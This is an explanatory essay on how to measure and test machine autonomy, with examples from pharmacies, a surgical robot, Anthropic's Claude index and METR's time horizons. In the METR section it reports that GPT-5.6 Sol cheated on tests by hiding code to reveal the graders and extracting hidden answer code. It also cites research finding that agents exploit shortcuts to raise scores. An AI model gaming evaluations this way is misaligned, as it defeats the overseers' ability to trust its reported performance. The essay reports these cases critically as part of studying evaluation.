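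In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude reached AL4 in 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It reached AL3 or higher in more than 90% of the work and did not reach AL5 in any of it.

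The index combines a level with a share, and the two are easy to confuse. The 26% is the share of Anthropic's work in which Claude reached a certain level, not the share of each task that Claude did or its progress towards full autonomy. Subtracting 26% from the figure of more than 90% leaves over 64% of the work at AL3, where people still direct the machine closely. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly kept "leads" in quotation marks, since in ordinary English the leader of a project also chooses the project.

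The top level, AL5, covers a longer process than the levels below it. At AL4, a person supplies a prompt and Claude works from there. At AL5, as Mint describes it, an AI system would also identify the problem, decide what work to do, and test and deploy the solution. Claude could therefore perform every step of an assigned task unaided and still not reach AL5, because someone else chose the task. The claim of "no full autonomy in any area" refers to this longer process.

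Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk in using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The risk is greatest at the border between AL3 and AL4, where a rater has to distinguish "large portions" of a task from "most" of it, and close direction from supervision. A slightly generous rater could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4. Generous rating would less easily explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the 26% figure itself if people with no stake in the result rated a sample of the same records.

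### Shares of steps

Expressing the degree of autonomy as the share of steps the machine performs avoids the need for named ranks. In the pharmacy process, the machine performs 8 of the 10 steps and the pharmacist performs the interaction check and the final check, so the machine's share is 0.8. The calculation is easy to repeat, and a share of 1 means full autonomy if the list of steps is complete.

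Any share below 1 depends on how someone divided the process into steps. If the manager splits the interaction check into three steps, perhaps one each for other drugs, allergies and existing illnesses, the machine performs 8 of 12 steps and its share drops to 0.67, even though nobody in the pharmacy has done anything differently.

Splitting steps can reverse the ranking of two machines. Suppose Machine A leaves only the interaction check to people, and Machine B leaves them to pick and count the tablets.

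| Machine | Share with ten steps | Share after splitting the interaction check in three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| B | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Neither list contains a mistake, but the manufacturer of A would prefer the list of ten steps and the manufacturer of B would prefer the list of twelve.

Measuring time instead of counting steps removes this problem, because splitting one step into three shorter ones doesn't change the total time. Suppose a prescription takes 600 seconds and the pharmacist's two checks take 300 of them. The machine's share by time is 300/600 = 0.5. Measuring time also helps with planning, because a pharmacist who spends 300 seconds on each prescription can keep up with at most 12 an hour.

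However, the share by time falls when the machine gets faster. If a new model does its eight steps in 100 seconds instead of 300, the whole process takes 400 seconds and the machine's share is 100/400 = 0.25, even though the pharmacist does the same work as before. By this measure, a slow machine would look more autonomous than a fast one with the same division of labor.

The remedy is to weight each step by the time a person would need for it. If a pharmacist working alone would spend 900 seconds on the machine's eight steps and 300 on her own two, the machine's share is 900/1,200 = 0.75, however fast it runs. This share measures how much human work the machine replaces. It is less useful for measuring danger, because a two-second decision to release a package can matter more than five minutes of packing. Someone worried about safety would want to weight the steps by the harm a mistake could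 do, so the machine's share depends on the reason for weighting them.

To calculate a share, the manager must also decide how to count a step that a human approves. If the machine compares the package with the prescription and the pharmacist approves the result, the manager might credit the machine with all of step 9, none of it, or half. Half is arbitrary, since an approval can take a second or can mean repeating the whole check. Reporting two shares is better, one for the steps the machine performs and one for the steps it completes without any human action.

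People also confuse the share of steps a machine does with the share of runs it finishes alone. Lassiter and Bent list two measures from a 2026 paper by Xu: the fraction of tasks in which a person had to step in, and the number of interventions per step. In the ten-step pharmacy, the pharmacist acts twice on every prescription, so people intervene in 100% of prescriptions but only 0.2 times per step. The machine does 80% of the steps but never finishes a prescription by itself, so a manager who hears only the 80% may wrongly think that the pharmacy could fill most prescriptions overnight without a pharmacist.

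### Antsaklis's product of goals and uncertainties

The most ambitious attempt at a single number tries to cover different jobs as well as different machines. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, published in 2020, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve all the goals by itself in the presence of all the uncertainties. Uncertainties are whatever might disturb the work, such as a gust of wind, a steep road or an aging engine. He then defines the level of autonomy L as a product:

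L = M_G × M_U

M_G measures the goals and should reflect their number, importance and complexity. M_U measures the uncertainties and reflects their number, size and frequency.

If two systems achieve the same goals and one can handle everything the other can and more, it is reasonable to call that one more autonomous. Antsaklis compares automatic airport trains with cars to show why autonomous cars are so much harder to build. The train runs on rails that no passenger will cross, while a car has to deal with pedestrians, traffic lights and other drivers. Under the process definition, both could be fully autonomous in their own trips, and they would differ in their operating conditions.

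Multiplying the scores for goals and uncertainties can give very different machines the same level of autonomy. Suppose a hospital robot scores 4 for goals, because it delivers meals, linen, drugs and samples, and 3 for uncertainties, because it works in quiet corridors. An underwater robot scores 2 for goals, because it only inspects pipes and photographs damage, and 6 for uncertainties, because it works in strong currents and murky water. Both have a level of 12 (4 × 3 and 2 × 6), although neither could do the other's work. The level also doesn't show whether people help either robot. If the hospital robot learns to deliver mail, its level rises to 15 (5 × 3), even if nurses still have to free it from the elevator as often as before.

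Antsaklis also gives a version that counts intervention directly:

L = M_G / M_I

Here M_I measures the outside intervention the system needs to achieve its goals. Antsaklis compares a home thermostat that residents must reset when they go out or go to bed with a smart one that uses sensors to do the same job. The smart one needs less intervention for the same goal, so it has a higher level of autonomy. The comparison would be the same under the process definition. But a machine that needs no intervention would have M_I = 0, and the score is divided by M_I, so Antsaklis sets the minimum at 0.1. A fully autonomous machine whose goals score 10 therefore gets a score of 100. With a minimum of 0.01, it would get 1,000.

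His worked example shows how much the scores depend on such choices. He scores the levels of self-driving cars twice, with the goals fixed at 10. He first makes intervention the inverse of uncertainty, then spaces the middle levels of intervention evenly.

| Level of car | Score with intervention as the inverse of uncertainty | Score with evenly spaced intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
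| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

A Level 4 car has four-fifths of the autonomy of a Level 5 car in one column and one-twentieth in the other. Both columns rank the cars in the same order, which Antsaklis took from the existing levels. The formula adds only the distances between the cars, and these depend entirely on the scores someone assigned. He suggests that entropy, a mathematical measure of unpredictability, could be used to quantify the uncertainties. That might give uncertainty a proper unit, but goals would still have none.

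Pittman proposes inferring a machine's level from its behavior alone when an observer knows nothing about its design. A program would record a vehicle's actions, compare them with a table of how people perform the same maneuvers, and count how many changes it would take to turn one sequence into the other. Scores from 0 to 1.9 would mean at least Level 1, and scores from 5 to 5.9 would mean Level 5. Pittman seems to reason that a vehicle that moves as if a person were driving may have a person at the controls. But engineers often want a self-driving car to drive as a careful person would, and the better they succeed, the lower it would score. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and reports no trial of it.

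### Comparing machines step by step

All these numbers require someone to decide how much one step is worth compared with another. It is possible to compare machines without deciding this. Take two machines, S and T, in the same process under the same conditions, and let h_i(S) be the human intervention that S needs at step i, ranked from none, through approval, to a person performing the step. Then:

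> S is more autonomous than T in the process if h_i(S) ≤ h_i(T) for every step i, and h_i(S) < h_i(T) for at least one step.

The table shows three pharmacy machines at the steps where people have anything to do.

| Step | Machine X | Machine Y | Machine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Check for interactions | Pharmacist performs | Pharmacist approves | No one |
| 5. Pick the drug | No one | No one | Technician performs |
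| 9. Check the package | Pharmacist performs | Pharmacist performs | No one |

Y is more autonomous than X, because it needs less help at step 3 and the same help everywhere else. Z can't be ranked against either, because it needs no pharmacist but does need someone to fetch the drugs. Ranking them by the share of steps completed without help would put Z first with 0.9, and X and Y equal with 0.8. This would hide the only indisputable difference, the one between X and Y, and would place Z above the others on the assumption that fetching a drug counts for less than two pharmacist's checks.

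That assumption suits a pharmacy that can't find a pharmacist for the night shift, but a pharmacist who works alone and wants to stay at her desk would reject it. So it is right not to rank Z until someone says what the ranking is for.

When each step either needs a person or doesn't, the step-by-step comparison keeps exactly those rankings that don't depend on how the steps are weighted. A machine that wins the comparison has a higher weighted share of steps that need no person, whatever positive weights anyone chooses. If two machines can't be ranked, each does better at some step, so either manufacturer can get the higher share by putting nearly all the weight on a step where its machine does better.

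The other property is that dividing the steps more finely can never reverse a ranking, whereas it did reverse the ranking of Machines A and B by shares. Suppose we give a divided step the highest rank of intervention found in any of its parts. If T needs no more help than S in any part, it needs no more help in any whole step, so S could not have been ahead before the division. A finer list can still show that two machines can't be ranked. For example, both may need a pharmacist for the interaction check, but one needs her only for allergies and the other only for existing illnesses.

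The method's weakness is how often it gives no answer. Suppose each of two machines had an even chance of needing help at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps and of the other machine. The chance that one could be ranked above the other would be

2 × [(3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰] ≈ 0.11

or about one pair in nine. Real machines do better than this, because they tend to need help with the same difficult steps, and a new model usually keeps the abilities of the old one. Even so, a buyer with eight machines on her list should expect to be able to rule out a few and then have to choose among the rest by deciding which steps matter to her. Ranking the interventions within a step can be awkward too, since it isn't obvious whether correcting a machine once is more or less than approving everything it does.

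### The dispute over levels

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued against the idea that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning autonomous systems. According to Pittman, they consider discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst.

One of their objections is that autonomy has more than one dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A cleaning robot might be able to work all night but need a guard to press a button before it enters each room. Another might be free to go anywhere but get stuck every ten minutes. No single scale can rank their autonomy, and improving the first robot would take a new rule, while the second would need better wheels.

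They also object that levels encourage designers to assume they can move work from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. When a pharmacy machine takes over counting, the pharmacist no longer handles the tablets, so she may lose her best chance of noticing that they are the wrong color. Her final check is still step 9, but it has become harder. A higher level would reflect the improvement in counting but not this added difficulty.

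The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar conclusion in 2012. It recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy because it thought they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It wanted designers to state instead which functions and responsibilities belong to people and which to computers, and to let that division change between phases of a mission. No single level would describe, for example, a flight in which an aircraft navigates by itself to a disaster area and then takes detailed instructions while it searches for survivors.

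Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and the engineer David Kaber answered the critics in separate papers in 2018. Endsley mainly argued that designers can't avoid the choice that levels describe. Someone has to decide whether a system will suggest actions, wait for approval or act by itself, and that choice affects the operator's workload and how well she understands what is going on. Kaber granted that the existing scales contain untested assumptions, but he saw this as a reason to improve them with better models and more experiments rather than abandon them.

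In 1999 Endsley and Kaber had people perform a simulated control task at ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the person or the computer monitored the situation, generated options, selected one and carried it out. People did best when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. Results were also worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

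These results are good evidence that the division of work matters, which supports Endsley against anyone who thinks the subject is meaningless. They are weaker evidence that levels form an ordered scale, because performance depended on which part of the task the computer did and didn't simply rise or fall as the computer did more. A designer using the findings would need to know who generates the options and who carries them out, and she would have to look up the definition of "Level 6" to find this out.

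The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to write down who does what, and each of Endsley and Kaber's levels is a short name for one such division of work. The critics are right that people forget the definitions and treat the names as a measure of progress. Bradshaw's point about changed work is also an objection to shares and step-by-step comparisons, which show who performs a step but not whether it has become harder. An engineer has to find that out by watching people do the remaining work.

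### Choosing between a profile and a single number

A profile lists the human intervention at each step, as in the table for Machines X, Y and Z. It is the better choice when the reader will act on a particular step. A manager planning a shift needs to know whether to hire a pharmacist or a technician, and a safety inspector needs to know whether anyone checks for interactions. Neither can learn this from a score of 0.8 or "Level 3". A profile is also better for comparing machines from different makers, because each maker could choose the weights in a score to favor its own product.

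One number is enough to follow a change when the process, the steps and the weights stay the same. If the pharmacy's share of prescriptions completed without help rises from 90% to 95% in a year, the increase is informative to the manager, even though another way of counting would have given different figures. Anthropic's index could also be useful for this if the company keeps its method fixed and publishes the figure regularly, as it plans to. However, its 26% shouldn't be compared with a figure from another company that divided its research differently. That would be like comparing Machines A and B after each manufacturer had drawn up its own list of steps.

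A level works well when a rule depends on a single clear threshold. A city that requires staff on every train without platform doors can write "below grade 4" into the rule, and everyone in the industry will know what it means. A level works badly as a target, because a company can reach the next one by automating whichever step is cheapest.

Anyone who publishes a level or a share should print the profile beside it. The pharmacy's profile takes only two lines because people act at just two of the ten steps. A pharmacist checks for interactions at step 3, and a pharmacist checks the package at step 9.

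## Testing the claim that a machine performs every step unaided

Suppose a new pharmacy machine comes with a profile that lists "no one" beside all ten steps. Before a hospital manager sends the night staff home, she needs to know whether the profile is accurate. A single demonstration is weak evidence, because a machine that often needs help can still fill one prescription without it. A proper test needs a process fixed in advance, a log of every intervention, enough runs, and a check that each run achieved its intended result.

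### Setting up the test

The manager and the manufacturer should agree on the process, its operating conditions and the number of runs before testing starts. If the number of runs isn't set in advance, the manufacturer could stop after a lucky streak. They should also report the results of every run.

An outside observer also needs to know what the process is. Pittman points out that existing measures of autonomy all depend on knowing a system's goals, and that watching its behavior can establish only a minimum level of autonomy. An observer who didn't know when each prescription started and ended couldn't tell whether a technician opening the pharmacy machine was helping with a prescription or servicing the machine between prescriptions.

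The log should show who acted, at which step, and whether the machine was waiting. It has to include people working remotely, such as someone who reads scanned prescriptions. The manufacturer's staff may not be the best people to keep the log, because someone who frees jams all day can easily stop thinking of that as help. A computer record of every pause is a useful check on their memory. The log should list the machine's corrections of its own mistakes separately, since they aren't interventions but show how often the machine nearly needed one.

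Someone also has to check the results. A pharmacist could open each package after it leaves the machine, count the tablets and compare the label with the prescription. If she corrects a mistake before the process ends, she has intervened. It is therefore easier to run the trial on dummy prescriptions, where she can leave mistakes alone without harming anyone.

### How reliability falls with the number of steps

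A machine that rarely needs help at any one step may still need it often in the process as a whole. If each of n steps succeeds unaided with probability p, and failures at different steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

P = pⁿ

| Each step succeeds unaided | All 10 steps | All 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 41.8% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

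To complete 17 steps unaided 99% of the time, a machine would need to succeed at each step about 99.94% of the time, which is one failure in roughly 1,700 steps.

Failures often aren't independent. A smudged prescription may cause the machine to fail both when it reads the dose and when it checks the package. When failures cluster in a few runs, more runs are clean. If each of 17 steps fails 1% of the time, the share of clean runs must be between 83%, when no two failures fall in the same run, and 99%, when all 17 steps fail together. The formula's 84.3% is near the bottom of that range, so it is a cautious estimate for a manager who knows only how often each step fails.

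A machine that corrects its own mistakes can do much better than the formula suggests. Suppose each step goes wrong 1% of the time, but the machine recovers from nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then need a person, and 98.3% of 17-step runs finish unaided. But the machine can correct only the mistakes it notices. If it reads 10 milligrams as 100 without noticing, it won't correct anything, and the log will show no error.

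### How many runs are enough

A clean record can be luck. If a machine needs help in a share q of its runs, independently of one another, the chance of n runs in a row without help is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest intervention rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20.

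| Runs, all without intervention | Highest intervention rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For about 30 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit. The limit is the highest rate of needing help that the runs don't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A machine with eight clean runs may never need help, but one that needs it a quarter of the time would have a 10% chance of the same record, so eight runs can't reliably distinguish the two.

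If a person helps once during the test, the manager needs about 473 runs in total, rather than 300, to show that the intervention rate is below 1%. The manufacturer may therefore be tempted to leave the intervention out of the log.

Counting steps instead of runs makes the evidence look larger without adding to it. Eight clean runs of 17 steps each contain 136 clean steps. If all the steps are equally reliable, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.2% per step. At that rate, 31% of 17-step runs would fail, the same as before.

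A company can also easily get eight clean runs by trying often enough. A machine that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has about a 25% chance of completing eight 17-step runs unaided. If the company tested the machine in batches of eight runs and published only a clean batch, it would have about a 95% chance of getting one within ten batches.

Runs that resemble each other also provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 test prescriptions come from 30 doctors, ten from each. If the machine handles one of a doctor's prescriptions well, it will probably handle the other nine well too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 runs provide as much evidence as about 107 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 3%.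 If all 300 prescriptions came from one doctor, the test would provide very little evidence about other doctors' prescriptions.

These calculations matter only when someone uses the record to predict what the machine will do next, because a complete log is enough to test a claim about past runs.

### A robot that clips and cuts

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that a surgical robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in its test, "operating fully autonomously without human intervention." The organs were outside the body, and the robot had not worked on any of them before. It closed and cut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood, which is one necessary part of removing a gallbladder.

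SRT-H consists of two AI models that control a da Vinci, a surgical robot that a surgeon normally operates by hand. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the experiment, the first model uses recent camera images to choose an instruction in ordinary language every three seconds, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. The second model turns the instruction and the images into movements. Both learned by imitating recordings of people operating the robot. In some recordings, the person deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected its position.

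The clipping and cutting has 17 steps, which Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, list in their description of the training data.

| Steps | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grasps the neck of the gallbladder |
| 2 to 7 | Places three clips on the left tube, moving back to its starting position after each |
| 8 and 9 | Cuts the left tube and moves back |
| 10 to 15 | Places three clips on the right tube, moving back after each |
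| 16 and 17 | Cuts the right tube and moves back |

In eight of the 17 steps, therefore, the robot moves back to get a new clip or a different instrument. It couldn't do either by itself. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the robot paused automatically while people loaded clips or swapped the clip applier and the scissors. Going by the list, each run needed four pauses for another clip on the same tube and three for a change of instrument, which makes 56 pauses over eight runs.

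Loading a clip partway through the process is an intervention, like changing a label roll while a package waits for its label. People intervened in all eight runs, so the robot was not fully autonomous in clipping and cutting.

The best defense of the original claim is that surgeons don't load their own clips either. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes this as work that a surgical nurse normally does, and we still say that a surgeon performed an operation when a nurse handed over the scissors. This is a good reason to say that the robot did the surgeon's part without help from a surgeon, but not that it worked "without human intervention", because it needed someone to load another clip after the first.

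The supervisor, by contrast, didn't have to do anything. Axel Krieger, one of the robot's developers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that a surgeon could always take over, but that the team "didn't need any interventions" in eight consecutive operations. He evidently didn't count the clips as interventions. Because the operations were consecutive, the team didn't leave out any failures between them, although eight successes in a row could still be luck. Krieger also said that the team ran the robot quite slowly so that people would have time to step in. In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, it was about 41% slower. Speeding it up would change the operating conditions, so it would need to be tested again.

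### What the eight runs leave open

The robot corrected its own mistakes an average of six times per run, according to ZME Science, a science news site. In one example on the developers' project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier approaches both tubes at once until the planning model redirects it to one. In another, the grasping tool misses the gallbladder and tries again.

These corrections explain how a fallible planner could produce a perfect record. It chose the right next step 97% of the time, was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was necessary, and picked the right correction only 70% of the time. It issues an instruction every three seconds, or 20 a minute. At 97% accuracy, if its errors were independent, all 20 would be right only 54% of the time. But a wrong instruction usually does little harm in the three seconds before the planner gets another chance.

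A robot that relies on corrections must also be very good at them. Six corrections per run over eight runs is about 48 recoveries without a failure, but that record is consistent with a robot that recovers from only 94% of its mistakes. If every unrecovered mistake needed a surgeon, such a robot would need one in about 31% of runs. To reduce that to 1%, it would have to recover from more than 99.8% of its mistakes.

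Even a low intervention rate would matter in practice. Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 gallbladder removals of this kind a year, according to Hansen and colleagues, so at a rate of 1% a surgeon would have to step in more than 7,500 times a year. Eight runs can't show whether the true rate is 1%, 10% or 30%.

The conditions were also easier than those in a hospital. For the training data, people first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible, held the organ upright and clamped the end of the duct. They left out about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A robot trained only on the other 90% may well need help with those cases. Organs from a dead animal also don't breathe or bleed. The developers tested the robot with red dye in place of blood, and it performed well even though it had never seen the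 dye in training. This shows that it could cope with a change in appearance, but not that its clips would stop a living artery from bleeding.

Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy", where the step is the whole clipping-and-cutting phase. Krieger told Science Friday that this phase was one of three large portions of the operation. News reports claimed more. ZME Science wrote that the robot "removed gallbladders" with no human intervention required, but noted near the end of the article that a person had reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. A fair summary is that the robot made every surgical movement in the clipping-and-cutting phase in all eight runs, while people supplied its clips and instruments and a surgeon could stop it.

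Changing instruments is hard enough that other researchers are studying it separately. *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) calls fully automated exchange throughout the operation a prerequisite for truly autonomous surgery. A person still controls its robot remotely, and the researchers hope to replace that control in stages.

A more recent experiment covered more of the operation but with much less autonomy. The American College of Surgeons reports that humanoid robots completed gallbladder removals in live pigs, including the dissection that people had done beforehand for SRT-H's training data. But surgeons directed the robots' movements from a distance, which a reader comparing only the two experiments' headlines could miss.

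Surgical robots are further behind. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. The review placed 86% of them at Level 1 of the medical scale, where the robot only assists the surgeon, and 6% at Level 3. It found none at Level 4 or 5.

### Completing the steps and achieving the result

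A machine can complete a process without help and still get the wrong result. Suppose the pharmacist checks the 1,000 prescriptions from the earlier trial, of which the machine completed 945 unaided, and finds six mistakes.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| No human intervention | 940 | 5 |
| Human intervention | 54 | 1 |

The machine worked unaided 94.5% of the time, and 99.4% of the packages were right. The manager would get a correct package without anyone's help 94.0% of the time, which is lower than either figure. A run supports the claim that a machine fills prescriptions autonomously only if it is both unaided and correct, because a process includes its result. The manager should still track help and errors separately, because a machine that often asks for help needs different repairs from one that often makes mistakes. The machine that makes mistakes is more dangerous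 because nobody is waiting to step in.

It is easy to tell whether a package of tablets is right, but checking the result can be the hardest part of testing an AI agent that writes software or does research.

### METR's three figures for one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon." It gives the model software tasks that take people from minutes to many hours, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the result as the time a model can keep running. A horizon of ten hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

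METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

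| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model was equally independent in all three rows. The figures differ only because METR changed what it counted as achieving the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and someone reading a log of only human interventions would have no reason to doubt that figure.

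Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for a claim about what the model did, because a programmer who copied the answer hasn't written the program, even if it passes every test. The choice may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

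Long tasks are also scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or more. A model that completed all five could still fail up to 45% of such tasks, by the same arithmetic as for the surgical robot. Repeating the same five tasks would help less than adding new ones, as with prescriptions from a single doctor.

A 50% horizon is also a much lower standard than most people mean by autonomous. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of human work. If it completes 11.3-hour tasks half the time, it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, so this figure is only rough. A manager who wants to leave an agent alone overnight needs to know its horizon at the reliability she requires.

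Most tests would not have caught the cheating. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2025 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which found that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect or penalize this. Kapoor and colleagues built a system that automatically analyzes agents' logs. It helps because it examines what an agent did instead of relying on the score, just as a pharmacist should open the package instead of relying on the machine's report that it was correct.

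Control over a test's publication also matters. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review, but it also says the public shouldn't rely on this kind of evaluation as formal oversight.

### Agents that do research

METR's figures leave out the help that people give an agent in ordinary use, which can be substantial. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), its agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

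OpenAI's figure is a share of successes, not of all tasks. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 80, with human help in 44 of those. Their success rate is 80%, but they completed only 36 tasks alone. A company could truthfully advertise the 80%, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share completed without help. OpenAI's figure is more useful than a success rate because it shows that most of the successes involved human help. It would be more useful with a list of what people did, since answering one question is very different from rewriting the agent's code.

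*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found the opposite combination. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the results in both cases. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two papers had a similar outcome.

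These agents have a good claim to a high degree of autonomy if the process is defined as building and running the experiments, but if it is defined as answering the research question, they went through the steps without answering it.

By the same arithmetic as before, rejections in both of only two cases are consistent with a true rejection rate as low as 22%. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they had also spent months on their own answers and may have been harder to please than other experts. Better evidence would come from reviewers who compared the agents' papers with human ones without knowing which were which. That would take far more work than counting tablets, and it would still need enough papers to rule out luck.

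## Why the claim ends where the process ends

Suppose the new pharmacy machine fills 3,000 prescriptions in a row in its test, all correctly and without help. The manager then has good evidence that it can fill prescriptions of that kind by itself. It doesn't follow that she can build the machine into a longer process without adding staff, that it will work as well elsewhere, that nobody needs to decide what it should do, or that it will do nothing else. Each of these conclusions fails for a different reason.

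### Joining two processes

The hospital also buys a delivery robot, which is fully autonomous in carrying a package from its own compartment to a ward. The pharmacy machine is fully autonomous until a package appears in its hatch. A porter then moves the package from the hatch to the robot. Both manufacturers have told the truth, but no ward gets its tablets without the porter. His ten-second task isn't a step in either process, so neither manufacturer's test would have revealed it.

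The surgical robot SRT-H, for example, paused seven times in each run for clips and instruments, which divided the run into eight stretches. Someone who tested each stretch separately would find the robot fully autonomous in all eight, but it was not fully autonomous over the whole run.

Replacing the porter with a conveyor belt might not be enough, because the robot has to be able to start from wherever the pharmacy machine finishes. In the notation of Goodrich and colleagues, G is the set of goal states of a task and I the set of states in which it may start. Process 1 can always lead straight into process 2 only if

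G₁ ⊆ I₂

which means that every successful end of process 1 is also a permitted start for process 2. If some packages are 12 inches long and the robot's compartment is 10 inches long, someone will have to repack them. Both machines could still have passed their own tests, because a 12-inch package is a success for the pharmacy machine and the robot's testers may have used only packages that fit.

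The same difficulty can arise inside one machine. Antsaklis notes that a control system may cope with fewer disturbances when engineers give it a second goal, such as following a changing target as well as staying stable. Similarly, a robot might be able to carry a tray of full glasses or hurry to a ward without help, but spill the drinks and need someone to clean up if it does both at once.

A long list of autonomous parts is therefore weak evidence that the whole is autonomous. Sifakis gives the example of factories in which small computers control the production machinery while qualified staff supervise and coordinate it. Every machine might run all day without help, and the factory could still stop if nobody decided which machine should run next.

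### Changing the operating conditions

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the device that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an older rocket on which it had worked well. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and a number that depended on this speed became too large for the space the software allowed for it. The device shut down, as its identical backup had done a moment earlier, and the rocket swerved off course. Engineers had not protected the software against this error because they reasoned that the number would stay within safe limits, as it did on Ariane 4.

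The software was no worse than before, but its good record was evidence about flights like those of Ariane 4, and people relied on it for a different kind of flight. Other failures of this sort are more gradual. In an example from Antsaklis, cruise control holds a car's speed until the road becomes too steep, and then the driver has to help.

A percentage can be misleading even within the tested conditions. Suppose the delivery robot makes 300 trips between hospital buildings, nine of them in rain, and completes 291 unaided. Its overall rate is 97%, but if the nine failures were the nine rainy trips, the test gives no evidence that it can work in rain. In a city where it rains during half of all trips, it would complete only about 50% of them unaided. Even if the robot had completed all 300 trips unaided, the nine in rain would rule out only intervention rates above 28% in rain, by the same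 formula (1 − 0.05^(1/9)).

A claim of full autonomy throughout a set of conditions allows no exceptions. If it is true, it holds for rainy trips as well as dry ones. But testers can easily check conditions one at a time and forget to combine them. A robot that copes with rainy days and dry nights may still get stuck on a rainy night.

### Carrying out a process and choosing it

A machine can perform every step of a process without helping to decide whether the process is worth carrying out. In the pharmacy, people decided that the hospital should fill prescriptions, that the process would end at the hatch, and that success meant the right tablets rather than the shortest wait.

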